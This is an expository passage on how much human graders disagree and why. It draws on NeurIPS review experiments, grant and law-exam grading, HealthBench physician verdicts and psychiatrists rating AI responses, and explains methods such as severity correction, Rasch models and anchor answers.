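The lower limit assumes that each item has one right verdict. That assumption is reasonable for a question like "Does this step follow?", but it fails when two treatment plans are both good and the graders prefer different ones, because neither grader is wrong.

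### Two committees for the same papers

The most direct way to measure how much a decision depends on the graders is to have two separate panels judge the same work. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has done this twice. In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence, who were in charge of selecting papers, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

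Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, while committees deciding at random with the same acceptance rate would have disagreed on 35%. The counts give a kappa of about 0.33 for 2014 and 0.34 for 2021, so agreement in both years was clearly better than chance but closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

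In 2021, the two committees agreed on 77% of papers, but they agreed much less often about which papers to accept. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, so a second run of the process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Only 14.9% of the papers rejected by one committee were accepted by the other.

Disagreement is worse at the very top. The two committees recommended 29 and 25 of these papers for special presentations, but only three papers were on both lists. They still agreed on whether to recommend a special presentation for more than 94% of the papers, because each committee recommended so few. Organisers who want only the best few answers as references should expect similar disagreement.

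Some of these disagreements were minor. The disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16% if we count it as agreement when one committee rejected a paper that the other barely accepted, or accepted a paper that the other nearly accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought, but received feedback on only 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the leaders said that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own decision in 45% and said that the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

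In 24 cases, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions. Unanimity among three or four graders is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially if they have talked to each other.

Some authors replied properly only to the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have affected the results somewhat.

Cortes and Lawrence also split the 2014 scores into the same three parts as in the four-answer example. The variance was 1.28 for the papers, 0.24 for the reviewers' generosity and 1.27 for the remainder, which gives a single-reviewer ICC of 0.46. After they corrected the scores for generosity, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the 0.50 they calculate from their model, but that is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, the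 model implies about 0.75. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, so the variance attributed to the papers includes some of the reviewers' shared opinion. If so, an ICC calculated within one panel overstates how closely a new panel would agree with it.

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also found no significant correlation between an accepted paper's score and how many citations it had received. They did find a correlation among rejected papers, and concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers probably had a narrow range of scores, so these findings are suggestive at best.

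### Grant reviewers

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has experts score research grant applications. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers on the quality of the applications, in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

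This result is less damning than it sounds because the applications were unusually similar. According to UW–Madison, where Pier did the work, all of them eventually received funding, some immediately and some after revision. The study shows that reviewers could not tell excellent applications from good ones, but they might have done much better at picking out bad ones.

The same group also studied how discussion affects agreement. Carnes and Pier report an alpha of only 0.08 among individual reviewers before they met. After panels discussed the applications, alpha rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between them, so different panels agreed no better than chance. Anyone who measured agreement only after discussion and within a single panel would have thought the process fairly reliable.

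Reviewers also disagree a lot when applications vary more in quality. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 reviews of successful and unsuccessful applications to four Norwegian funders. The ICC for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised it to 0.50 to 0.65. To reach 0.75, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, which few could afford.

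### Law examinations

Legal essays resemble many reference answers because they are long, rely on argument and often allow more than one defensible solution. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, had professors from 16 US law schools grade the same 80 answers to a question about contracts. When the professors graded on a five-point scale, the ICC was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the panel's average.

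Both figures describe the same grades, but a student with only one grader gets the reliability of 0.58. The 0.96 means that another panel of similar professors would probably produce nearly the same averages. It doesn't show that the averages measured legal skill. The length of an answer correlated at 0.56 with its average grade, and when two people without legal training graded the answers, their average correlated at 0.63 with the professors'. The professors may have been rewarding length and general writing ability to some extent, though better students may also simply write more, and a layperson can recognise a clear argument.

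*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts. The graders had a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On average, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on a scale from 0 to 18.

That gap is huge, but it is between the two most extreme of about 15 graders. If the grades for each script were roughly normally distributed, two randomly chosen graders would differ by about two points. If each script also deserved exactly one grade, the argument above implies that their average error would be at least one point. In another set of German case solutions, three reviewers who graded blind had a single-grader ICC of 0.63.

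### Disagreement about what can be graded

Graders sometimes disagree about whether they can judge an answer. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that runs measurements on tiny electronic devices and interprets the results. An expert graded 561 statements from the agent's work as correct, partly correct, wrong or unverifiable. A second expert independently graded 212 of them. Neither expert was told which test run a statement came from.

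Both experts graded the same 145 statements. They differed on 51, so they agreed on 65%, and the weighted kappa was 0.38. Gomez and colleagues had predicted at least 70% agreement. Most of the differences were small, and only nine were between "correct" and "wrong". If each statement had one right grade, the experts' average error rate on these 145 was at least 18%.

The 65% leaves out the other 67 statements, which at least one expert considered unverifiable. The first expert called 24 statements unverifiable and the second called 51, but only eight were the same, when about six would be expected by chance. The experts therefore hardly agreed on which statements a grader could check. The first expert marked 32 of the second's 51 as correct.

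If "unverifiable" counts as a fourth grade, the experts agreed on 102 of 212 statements, or 48%. These were 94 statements to which both gave the same grade and eight that both called unverifiable. Neither 48% nor 65% is the true figure, because they measure different things, but a study that reports only the higher one overstates how settled the grading was. Organisers who let graders skip answers should always report how often they did so and whether they skipped the same ones.

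Moderate agreement can be enough for some purposes. Gomez and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the agent reasoned better when it had access to the laboratory's collected knowledge. Under both experts' grades, every run with that knowledge scored higher than every run without it. For the second expert, though, the lowest score with it was 0.804 and the highest without it was 0.802, so a different grade on a single statement could have reversed their order.

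### Why agreement figures rarely compare across fields

These figures can't be compared directly, because they depend on the measure, the number of graders and the work being graded, and the studies differ in all three. They don't show, for example, that law professors agree more than grant reviewers.

An agreement figure may describe a single grader or the average of several. For the same 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund, Hesselberg and colleagues cite an ICC of 0.26 for a single reviewer, while *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites ICCs of 0.38 to 0.55 for average ratings. Comparing the single-reviewer figure for Austria with an average-based figure for another country would mix differences in agreement with differences in panel size.

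Percentages have a similar problem. Relative to chance, GDPval's human graders agreed slightly more often than the NeurIPS committees did in 2021, even though their raw agreement was lower (71% compared with 77%), because chance agreement was higher at NeurIPS.

One weakness of the ICC is that it falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the graders are just as careful. If we remove answer 4, the worst one, from the four-answer table, the other three answers keep the same scores, but the single-grader ICC drops from 0.35 to below zero, which researchers normally treat as zero. This happens because most of the difference that the graders agreed on was between answer 4 and the rest.

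*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* describes research that summarised seven earlier studies of grant reviewers, with ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50. Several of those studies included only a narrow selection of applications, such as the top 18%. The researchers found higher ICCs when they analysed the full range.

A measure based on the distance between scores can even reverse which group of reviewers appears to agree more. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated the *average deviation*, which is how far a reviewer's score typically lies from the average score for the same application. Of the four funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest average deviation, 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 7. But it also had the lowest ICC, 0.18, because its scores varied little from one application to another. Reviewers for another funder, the Kavli Trust, were typically a full point from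 the average but had a higher ICC, 0.26.

The choice of measure can also affect comparisons between academic fields. The Austrian study used the ICC and found the highest reliability in the humanities. Hesselberg and colleagues used the average deviation and found the most disagreement there. They think the choice of measure probably explains part of the contradiction, along with differences in procedures and reviewers. Their humanities result comes almost entirely from a single funder, so it may reflect how that funder's panels work.

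Graders can also agree closely because nearly all the work they are grading is good. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers of European Union research grant proposals, and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. If nearly every proposal deserves a high score, reviewers will give similar scores without needing to tell the proposals apart.

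To compare grader agreement in two fields fairly, researchers would have to use the same scale and the same number of independent graders per answer, on answers that vary about equally in quality. This is rarely possible, so it is more useful to compare two ways of grading the same answers, for example with and without a rubric. If organisers publish the individual scores from before any discussion, including the gaps where a grader declined to judge, other people can make these comparisons with whichever measure they need.

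## Finding out why graders disagree

Suppose one grader gives a reference answer 0.8 out of 1 and another gives it 0.3. One of them may have skipped a paragraph, or they may disagree about what a doctor owes a patient. Agreement statistics don't distinguish between these cases, though rereading the answer would resolve only the first.

Organisers who don't look for the cause of a disagreement may assume that somebody made a mistake. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on data labelling and includes interviews with ten researchers who had done it. It cites a study of managers who often treated all judgements with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of workers for them. When that many people disagree, unclear instructions or material are a more likely explanation, and new workers would have the same trouble.

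### Six causes of disagreement

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A grader changes the grade after rereading the answer alone | Have graders recheck before they compare grades |
| Different readings | Graders summarise the question or the answer differently | Rewrite the unclear text and grade again |
| Missing information | The grade depends on a fact that nobody has supplied | Supply the fact, or ask for one grade per possibility |
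| Different standards | Graders see the same merits and faults but disagree about how much is enough | Agree on example answers for each score |
| Different professional values | Graders agree on what the answer does but not on what it should do | State whose values apply, or keep the grades separate |
| Real uncertainty | Graders give wide ranges and agree about what is unknown | Record the ranges and don't force a verdict |

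The first two causes can account for much of the disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators labelled what toxic Reddit comments implied, then reviewed 47 English comments and sorted their disagreements by cause. At first, all three had given the same answer for 34–82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected their errors and counted answers they considered equally right as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of the comments for every question. For example, one comment discussed both an earthquake in Turkey and President Erdoğan's religious politics. One label described harm to Muslim Turks and another described bad behaviour by the president, and the annotators accepted both. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible interpretations.

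These figures may be a little too favorable. Schouten and colleagues included only comments where the annotators already agreed on the basics, such as whether there was a toxic implication. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, so they may have been too polite about each other's answers.

Experts sometimes disagree because they are looking at different things. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) watched three sleep technologists discuss recordings after disagreeing about the patient's stage of sleep. In some cases, the technologists agreed as soon as somebody adjusted the display. Graders of written answers can have the same problem if only one of them has opened the sources.

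A difference in standards is harder to notice because each grader can be consistent. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists sorted 50 cancer cases into four categories, ranging from "supported" to "insufficient information". The first matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 cases and the second on 34. Nine of the second oncologist's 16 disagreements with the benchmark were among the ten cases it labelled "insufficient information". One possible explanation in the paper is that the first oncologist applied the definitions strictly, while the second followed preferred clinical practice. If so, a training session might remove most of the disagreement, but it wouldn't show that the definitions were good.

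Harvey and colleagues group values, beliefs and opinions together as subjectivity, and suggest better instructions or categories as the remedy. This works if the organisers are willing to say which values graders should apply. Graders then know what to do, but the organisers may still have picked the wrong values.

Having the same person grade an answer more than once helps organisers find inconsistent graders and tell stable views from passing moods. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-processing research reported such a check.

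The mix of causes also depends on the subject. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, notes that existing lists of causes are largely specific to one field, and that the study that found subjectivity to be the main cause looked only at offensive language. Organisers therefore need to find out what causes disagreement on their own questions.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

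In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to medical questions, physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. The HealthBench paper reports that physicians agreed with one another 55–75% of the time, about as often as they agreed with an AI grader. It calls disagreement "inherent in the exercise" and lists many possible sources, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and risk tolerance.

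Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tried to measure how much such sources contribute. They analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer judged on one criterion, and nearly all had exactly two graders. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Unanimity in the other 77.5% is outside the developers' range, so the developers must have measured agreement differently. Since the physicians passed 77% of answers, they would often have agreed by chance, and kappa comes to a little under 0.4.

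Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

- **Physicians, 2.4%.** Some physicians pass more answers than others, but the differences are small.
- **Criteria, 15.8%.** Answers meet some of the 34 criteria more often than others.
- **Individual cases, 81.8%.** This is everything that neither the physician's general leniency nor the criterion explains.

The 81.8% includes variation that the physicians agreed on, as well as disagreement that nobody can explain, because the model has no separate term for the case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference counts towards the 81.8% even when every physician agrees about both answers.

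By a rough calculation, disagreement between physicians on the same case makes up about 60% of all the variation in grades, and general leniency accounts for only 2.4 percentage points of that. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, two physicians' grades have a variance of 0.5 when they split and 0 when they agree. They split about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18.

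Borgohain and Mariathas also analysed disagreement directly and found that the criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. None of the 300 pairwise comparisons between 26 medical specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement. HealthBench's own labels for a question's theme and the quality being assessed did not reduce the 81.8% either. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

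This suggests that organisers would have gained little by replacing a few harsh graders. It is less clear whether they should match graders to their specialty. Physicians who graded within their own field did not disagree less, but Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that person had graded.

Disagreement was highest for answers of middling quality. This makes sense because graders have less to argue about when an answer is clearly good or bad, but it is partly a result of how the study measured quality. Borgohain and Mariathas used the share of passes, and when two physicians grade a case, a pass rate of 50% means they disagreed. When Borgohain and Mariathas left the case in question out of the quality measure, the pattern became much weaker but did not disappear.

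The most useful result concerns the questions. For 8,526 cases, physicians had already made a separate group decision about what kind of uncertainty, if any, the question contained.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

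The odds of disagreement are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For questions with missing context or ambiguous wording, the odds are 0.28/0.72, or 0.39. For questions without uncertainty, they are 0.132/0.868, or 0.15. The ratio of these odds is about 2.55, but disagreement was only a little more than twice as common (28% versus 13.2%).

Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. This mainly means that the type is a poor guide to any particular case, since physicians still agreed on 72% of the cases in the group with the most disagreement. Even so, if clearer questions could lower that group's disagreement rate to 13.2%, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, or by nearly a third. This estimate may be optimistic, because the study compares different questions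 instead of the same questions before and after clarification. The unclear questions may have differed in other ways, such as the criteria that physicians had to apply.

One possible reason real medical ambiguity made no difference is that physicians who know the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should say so. They can recognise an answer that exaggerates the evidence for one treatment without agreeing on which treatment is best. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.82 to 1.25.

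Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, and some of it may be random variation in each physician's grading. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

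### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In HealthBench, unclear questions were the best-supported cause of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement to professional values instead. Three certified psychiatrists graded 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm, from 1 to 5. They first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and practising together.

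Despite this training, the ICC for a single grader ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so at most 30% of the variation in single grades reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three graders' grades raised the ICC to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists tended to disagree more on topics where bad advice is more dangerous. Their grades differed from their average by about 0.6 points for responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 points for responses about ADHD.

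Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45–60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a response could hurt someone and generally passed those that couldn't. Expert B worried that people would close the chat if a response was safe but cold. Expert C cared most about the user's culture and circumstances and wanted the AI's limits made explicit.

The largest gap was on boundaries and disclaimers, where A's grades averaged 3.82 and C's 2.13. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In the interview, C explained that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues consider this a conflict of values about the proper role of AI, in which both sides are defensible.

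The rubric's wording may explain part of the gap more simply. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the AI's role plus a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A response that has no disclaimer but recommends a professional and doesn't overstep fits neither description. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral.

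The organisers could have asked separately whether the response contained a disclaimer and whether it overstepped. The psychiatrists would probably have agreed much more often about the disclaimer. They might still have disagreed about whether every response needs one, but the organisers could have decided that before grading began.

The harm grades also fit the interviews less well than Jafari and colleagues suggest. In their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so if C followed the rubric, C's high averages, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, mean that C saw less harm than A or B did. Jafari and colleagues take them as a sign that C saw the most. All three psychiatrists gave average harm grades of about 4 or higher, so there may have been few real differences in harm to detect, which would by itself lower the ICC.

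The interviews are still good evidence that the psychiatrists wanted different things from an AI, but weaker evidence of how much this affected the grades. With only one psychiatrist for each outlook, nobody can separate the effect of the outlook from a personal habit, such as avoiding high scores. The evidence is also weaker because the psychiatrists explained their grades afterwards and each graded every response only once.

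### LMCA's rating test

Cooper and colleagues tested what happens when graders discuss their disagreements. They chose 52 critiques of 19 positions from LMCA, their dataset of rated arguments. Four people rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth rated the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed and revised their scores for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and for some more time in writing. They were told to change a score because of an argument about the critique itself, not merely because others disagreed.

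The table shows how far each rater's scores were from the group's final average, measured by the weighted loss that Cooper and colleagues also use to score AI models. A rater who was off by 0.1 on every score would have a distance of 0.1.

| Distance from the final average | The 23 critiques everyone rated | All 52 critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.064–0.149 | 0.081–0.127 |
| After discussion | 0.044–0.065 | 0.058–0.069 |

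The raters reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two people. The most common causes had been different interpretations of the texts and different views about how much detail a critique needs to refute a position, though some disagreements were about whether an argument worked. Large gaps on correctness often arose because someone had misjudged at a glance how much of a critique was true, and these were usually easy to fix.

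Discussion may account for less of the improvement than the table suggests. Before seeing anyone else's ratings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her own, with AI judgements available for comparison. This reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Everyone ended up between 0.058 and 0.069, so most of her improvement came before the discussion started. She thought the double-checking helped much more than the AI judgements. This is only one person, and the margins of error are fairly wide, but it suggests that organisers should try rechecking before they pay for meetings.

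Three disputes remained large:

- **An interpretation.** The raters understood a text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- **An intuition.** The raters still disagreed about the comparison between the person born without legs and the one whose government had removed them.
- **An objection that the position may already have allowed for.** The position wanted the state to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts this choice, so it is unclear how much the reply adds. The four published overall scores for it are 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70.

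The second dispute is probably the hardest to settle. A fuller text might have helped with the others, for example if the relocation proposal had included a reason why equality should outweigh free choice.

### Does discussion clear things up or create conformity?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication, in which graders or another expert settle a disagreement, would have helped their psychiatrists. They question whether there was a correct grade to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that longer training might have produced conformity instead of independent judgement, and that agreement would have required someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy.

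These are reasonable worries, but the study didn't test them. The psychiatrists practised together before grading but apparently never discussed their grades afterwards. A discussion might at least have shown that A and C were reading the same line of the rubric differently.

Cooper and colleagues tested discussion, but they can't rule out conformity. Their raters were all in one group, and people may give way to colleagues without noticing, whatever their instructions say. When Carnes and Pier studied grant reviewers, discussion produced fairly close agreement within each panel but none between panels. A second LMCA group might likewise have settled on different scores.

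Both sides could be right, because their graders disagreed about different things. LMCA's raters mostly disagreed about what a text meant or how much it had to prove, and one rater can often settle that by pointing to a sentence another overlooked. The psychiatrists had to judge how an AI should treat a vulnerable stranger, and they couldn't settle that by pointing to a sentence in the response. Jafari and colleagues had also chosen psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical orientations, whereas LMCA's raters had worked together on the same dataset.

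Schaekermann and colleagues found some support for each side in a study of 4,543 disputed sleep classifications by 36 experts. Adjudication resolved some disagreements but not others. The experts' backgrounds, the data and the clarity of the guidelines affected both whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement. In an earlier face-to-face session, the discussion sometimes favoured the people who were most dominant or seemed most expert, so the researchers hid everyone's identity in the main study.

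Organisers can test whether their discussions produce conformity, ideally by having two separate groups discuss the same answers. If both groups move towards the same grades, they have probably cleared up misunderstandings, although they could still share a mistake. If each group agrees internally but not with the other, the discussion has mostly produced conformity. An easier check is to ask everyone who changes a grade which point changed their mind, and to have them grade the answer again in private a few weeks later.

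### Logging causes and regrading

Graders can exchange reasons without having to agree. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related and explained each label. In a second round, they reviewed all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, including their own, without seeing who wrote them, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. If annotators reject their own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, both labels may be reasonable.

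Organisers could combine this with the other lessons as follows:

1. **Set a threshold.** Before the grading starts, decide which disagreements to investigate, for example gaps of more than 0.3 or any split over whether to accept the answer.
2. **Have graders recheck alone.** Include some answers on which they agreed, so that the request doesn't reveal a dispute. Log any corrected mistake as a slip.
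3. **Exchange reasons without names.** Each grader marks every reason as valid, invalid or unclear.
4. **Find the earliest difference.** Ask each grader what the question asks, what the answer claims, which facts they assumed and what a good answer would need. Someone who did not grade the answer logs the first point at which they differ, because later differences may only follow from it.
5. **Apply the remedy and regrade.** If the text has changed, everyone grades it again, along with one person who has not seen the old version.
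6. **Record what remains.** Keep the blind, rechecked and final grades, the cause of the disagreement and the reason for each change.

Recording whether a disagreement matters also helps. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two annotators and sorted them into categories. The categories distinguished between answers that meant the same thing, errors that would not affect a clinical decision, and conclusions that would change how doctors managed the patient. Organisers with little money should investigate the last kind first.

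For example, suppose a reference answer recommends that a hospital use an AI system to decide which patients doctors see first. Grace gives it 0.8, Hugo 0.4 and Ines 0.3. When Hugo rechecks his grade, he finds a paragraph on error rates that he had missed, and raises it to 0.7. Ines had assumed that the hospital has no doctor on duty at night, which the question doesn't say. The organisers add to the question that a doctor is always on duty. When everyone grades the answer again, only Ines changes her grade, raising it to 0.5. She still thinks that no patient should have to wait because of a machine's decision, and Grace disagrees.

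The log now records a slip, a missing fact and a difference in values as the reasons the graders disagreed. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.67, and users of the reference can read an explanation of the remaining gap. If the organisers had only averaged the first three grades, they might have discarded a fairly good answer.

The person who logs the causes can also make mistakes, especially in telling a difference in standards from a difference in values. A second person should log a sample independently, and the organisers should merge any causes that the two can't reliably tell apart. After a few dozen disputes, the organisers can use the log to decide what to spend money on. If most disputes come from unclear questions, rewriting the questions will probably help more than hiring another grader.

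## Correcting for severity, bias and misplaced confidence

Some disagreements between graders follow a pattern, and organisers can correct those with arithmetic, without a meeting. If one grader scores every answer about two points lower than a colleague, organisers can measure the gap and remove it. This is *scale calibration*, which makes a score mean the same quality whoever gives it. *Confidence calibration* concerns whether graders who say they are 90% sure are right about 90% of the time. The two problems are separate, since a grader can be harsh without being overconfident, and vice versa.

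### Removing severity from the scores

In the four-answer table used earlier to calculate the ICC, A's scores average 7, B's 5 and C's 6. Subtracting each grader's average from their scores and adding back the overall average of 6 removes these differences in severity. This lowers each of A's scores by one point, raises each of B's by one and leaves C's unchanged.

| Answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
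| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B now agree exactly, though they never gave an answer the same score before. C still scores answer 2 three points higher than they do and answer 3 three points lower. Correcting for severity can't remove this difference, because C prefers a different answer and is no harsher than the others overall.

Severity does the most harm when graders see different answers, as they usually do in a large collection. Suppose only B grades answer 1 and only A grades answer 2, and both answers get a 6. Correcting for B's severity and A's leniency changes the scores to 7 and 5. If the organisers accept answers that score at least 6, both pass before the correction but only answer 1 passes after it.

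The correction brings the graders' scores closer together, but it may not bring them closer to the right standard. The scores in the table average 6 before and after, so if all three graders are too generous, the corrected scores will be too. Exam boards in England set the standard by treating the most senior examiner's marks as the most "true", according to *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) by Ofqual, the country's exams regulator. Organisers could do the same with whichever grader did best on the seed questions, but they would then adopt that person's strictness along with their judgement.

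Correcting for severity helps more when severity accounts for a larger share of the variation in ratings. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) asked participants in the NeurIPS 2022 conference to rate the quality of reviews that other people had written about submitted papers. They split the ratings into quality, severity and a remainder, as in the ICC calculation. Among raters who had not handled the paper themselves, the variance of severity was 0.44 times that of quality, and the variance of the remainder was 1.47 times. Quality therefore accounted for about 34% of the variation in single ratings, and removing severity perfectly would have raised this to only 41%.

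Correcting for severity would have helped even less with HealthBench's physicians, because they differed so little in general leniency. The correction takes little work if the grades already exist, but most disagreement will remain.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Adding and subtracting points causes trouble at the ends of a scale. If B gives an answer 10 out of 10, the correction turns it into an 11. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, avoids this by working with the probability of each score:

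ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − step(k)

Here P(k) is the chance that a particular grader gives a particular answer *k* points on a particular criterion. Quality is a property of the answer, severity of the grader and difficulty of the criterion. The last term is how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 points to *k*.

For example, suppose that graders can only pass or fail an answer, and that the difficulty and the step are both zero. The chance of a pass then depends on the answer and the grader as follows:

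| Grader | Severity | Middling answer (quality 1) | Excellent answer (quality 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | −1 | 88% | 99% |
| Average | 0 | 73% | 98% |
| Severe | 1 | 50% | 95% |

A severe grader greatly lowers the score of a middling answer but barely affects the score of an excellent one. Subtracting a fixed number of points would miss this difference.

Software finds the values that make the actual grades most likely. It estimates all of them together, so it can account for one grader having had the harder criteria or the weaker answers. Nagl cites a 1994 study that used the model on grades for written compositions, as evidence that graders differ in severity even when they share a rubric.

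The basic model gives each grader a single severity, which is often too simple. For example, the psychiatrist who was harshest about disclaimers in AI responses was the most lenient about potential harm. Organisers can estimate a separate severity for each criterion, but they need more grades. The model also assumes that, apart from chance, all graders would rank the answers the same way. It would treat C's preference for answer 2 as noise, even if C had noticed something that A and B missed.

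### Anchor answers

A low average may mean that a grader is severe, or only that the grader was given worse answers. If grader A grades answers 1 and 3 and grader B grades answers 2 and 4, we can't tell from their averages alone which explanation is right.

| Answer | Grader | Original score | After centring | After using an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 8 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 6.5 | 8 |
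| 2 | B | 4 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 5.5 | 4 |

A's scores average 8.5 and B's average 3.5. Centring treats the whole five-point gap as severity, but we know from the full table that severity accounts for only two points. The other three are there because A happened to get the two answers that both graders consider better. After centring, answer 2 ties with answer 3 and beats answer 1, so the correction has made the ranking worse.

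The Rasch model can't solve this either if the two graders have no answers in common and no other graders link them. Any severity for B would fit the grades equally well, as long as the quality of the answers B graded changed to match.

The usual solution is to have graders score some of the same answers, called *anchor answers*. If B also grades answer 1 and gives it a 6, compared with A's 8, the organisers can see the two-point gap in severity. They can subtract a point from A's scores and add one to B's, which gives the last column. Graders don't all need to share the same anchors. If A and B have some answers in common, and B and C have others, the organisers can still compare A with C through B.

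Unlike a seed question, an anchor doesn't need a known right answer. If two graders score the same essay on machine consciousness, organisers can compare how severe they are even if nobody knows what score the essay deserves. Organisers can therefore pick anchors from the references they have to review anyway, ideally a mix of good, bad and middling ones.

One anchor is rarely enough, because two graders may score the same answer differently for reasons unrelated to severity. In the four-answer table, the remainders have a variance of 2, so the gap between two graders' scores on one anchor would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. That is as large as the difference in severity between A and B. With 16 anchors, the standard deviation of the average gap falls to half a point. A grader who charges $100 an hour and needs an hour per answer would charge $1,600 to grade all 16.

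Severity can also change over the weeks of a long review. According to Nagl, high-stakes examinations use hidden scripts with known scores to catch this drift. Organisers without known scores can place a few anchors near the start and others near the end, then check whether the gaps between graders have changed.

Averaging the scores of a severe grader and a lenient one may be no better than averaging those of any two graders. Ofqual describes two studies that tried something similar with school examinations. In the first, from 1976, ten examiners marked 100 English scripts, and systematic pairing had a negligible benefit over ordinary double marking. In the second, from 2005, randomly chosen pairs brought marks closer to a senior examiner's than selected pairs did. Perhaps the examiners' severity was too small or too changeable to be worth balancing, which is another reason to measure it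 before trying to correct it.

### When researchers blame low agreement on scale differences

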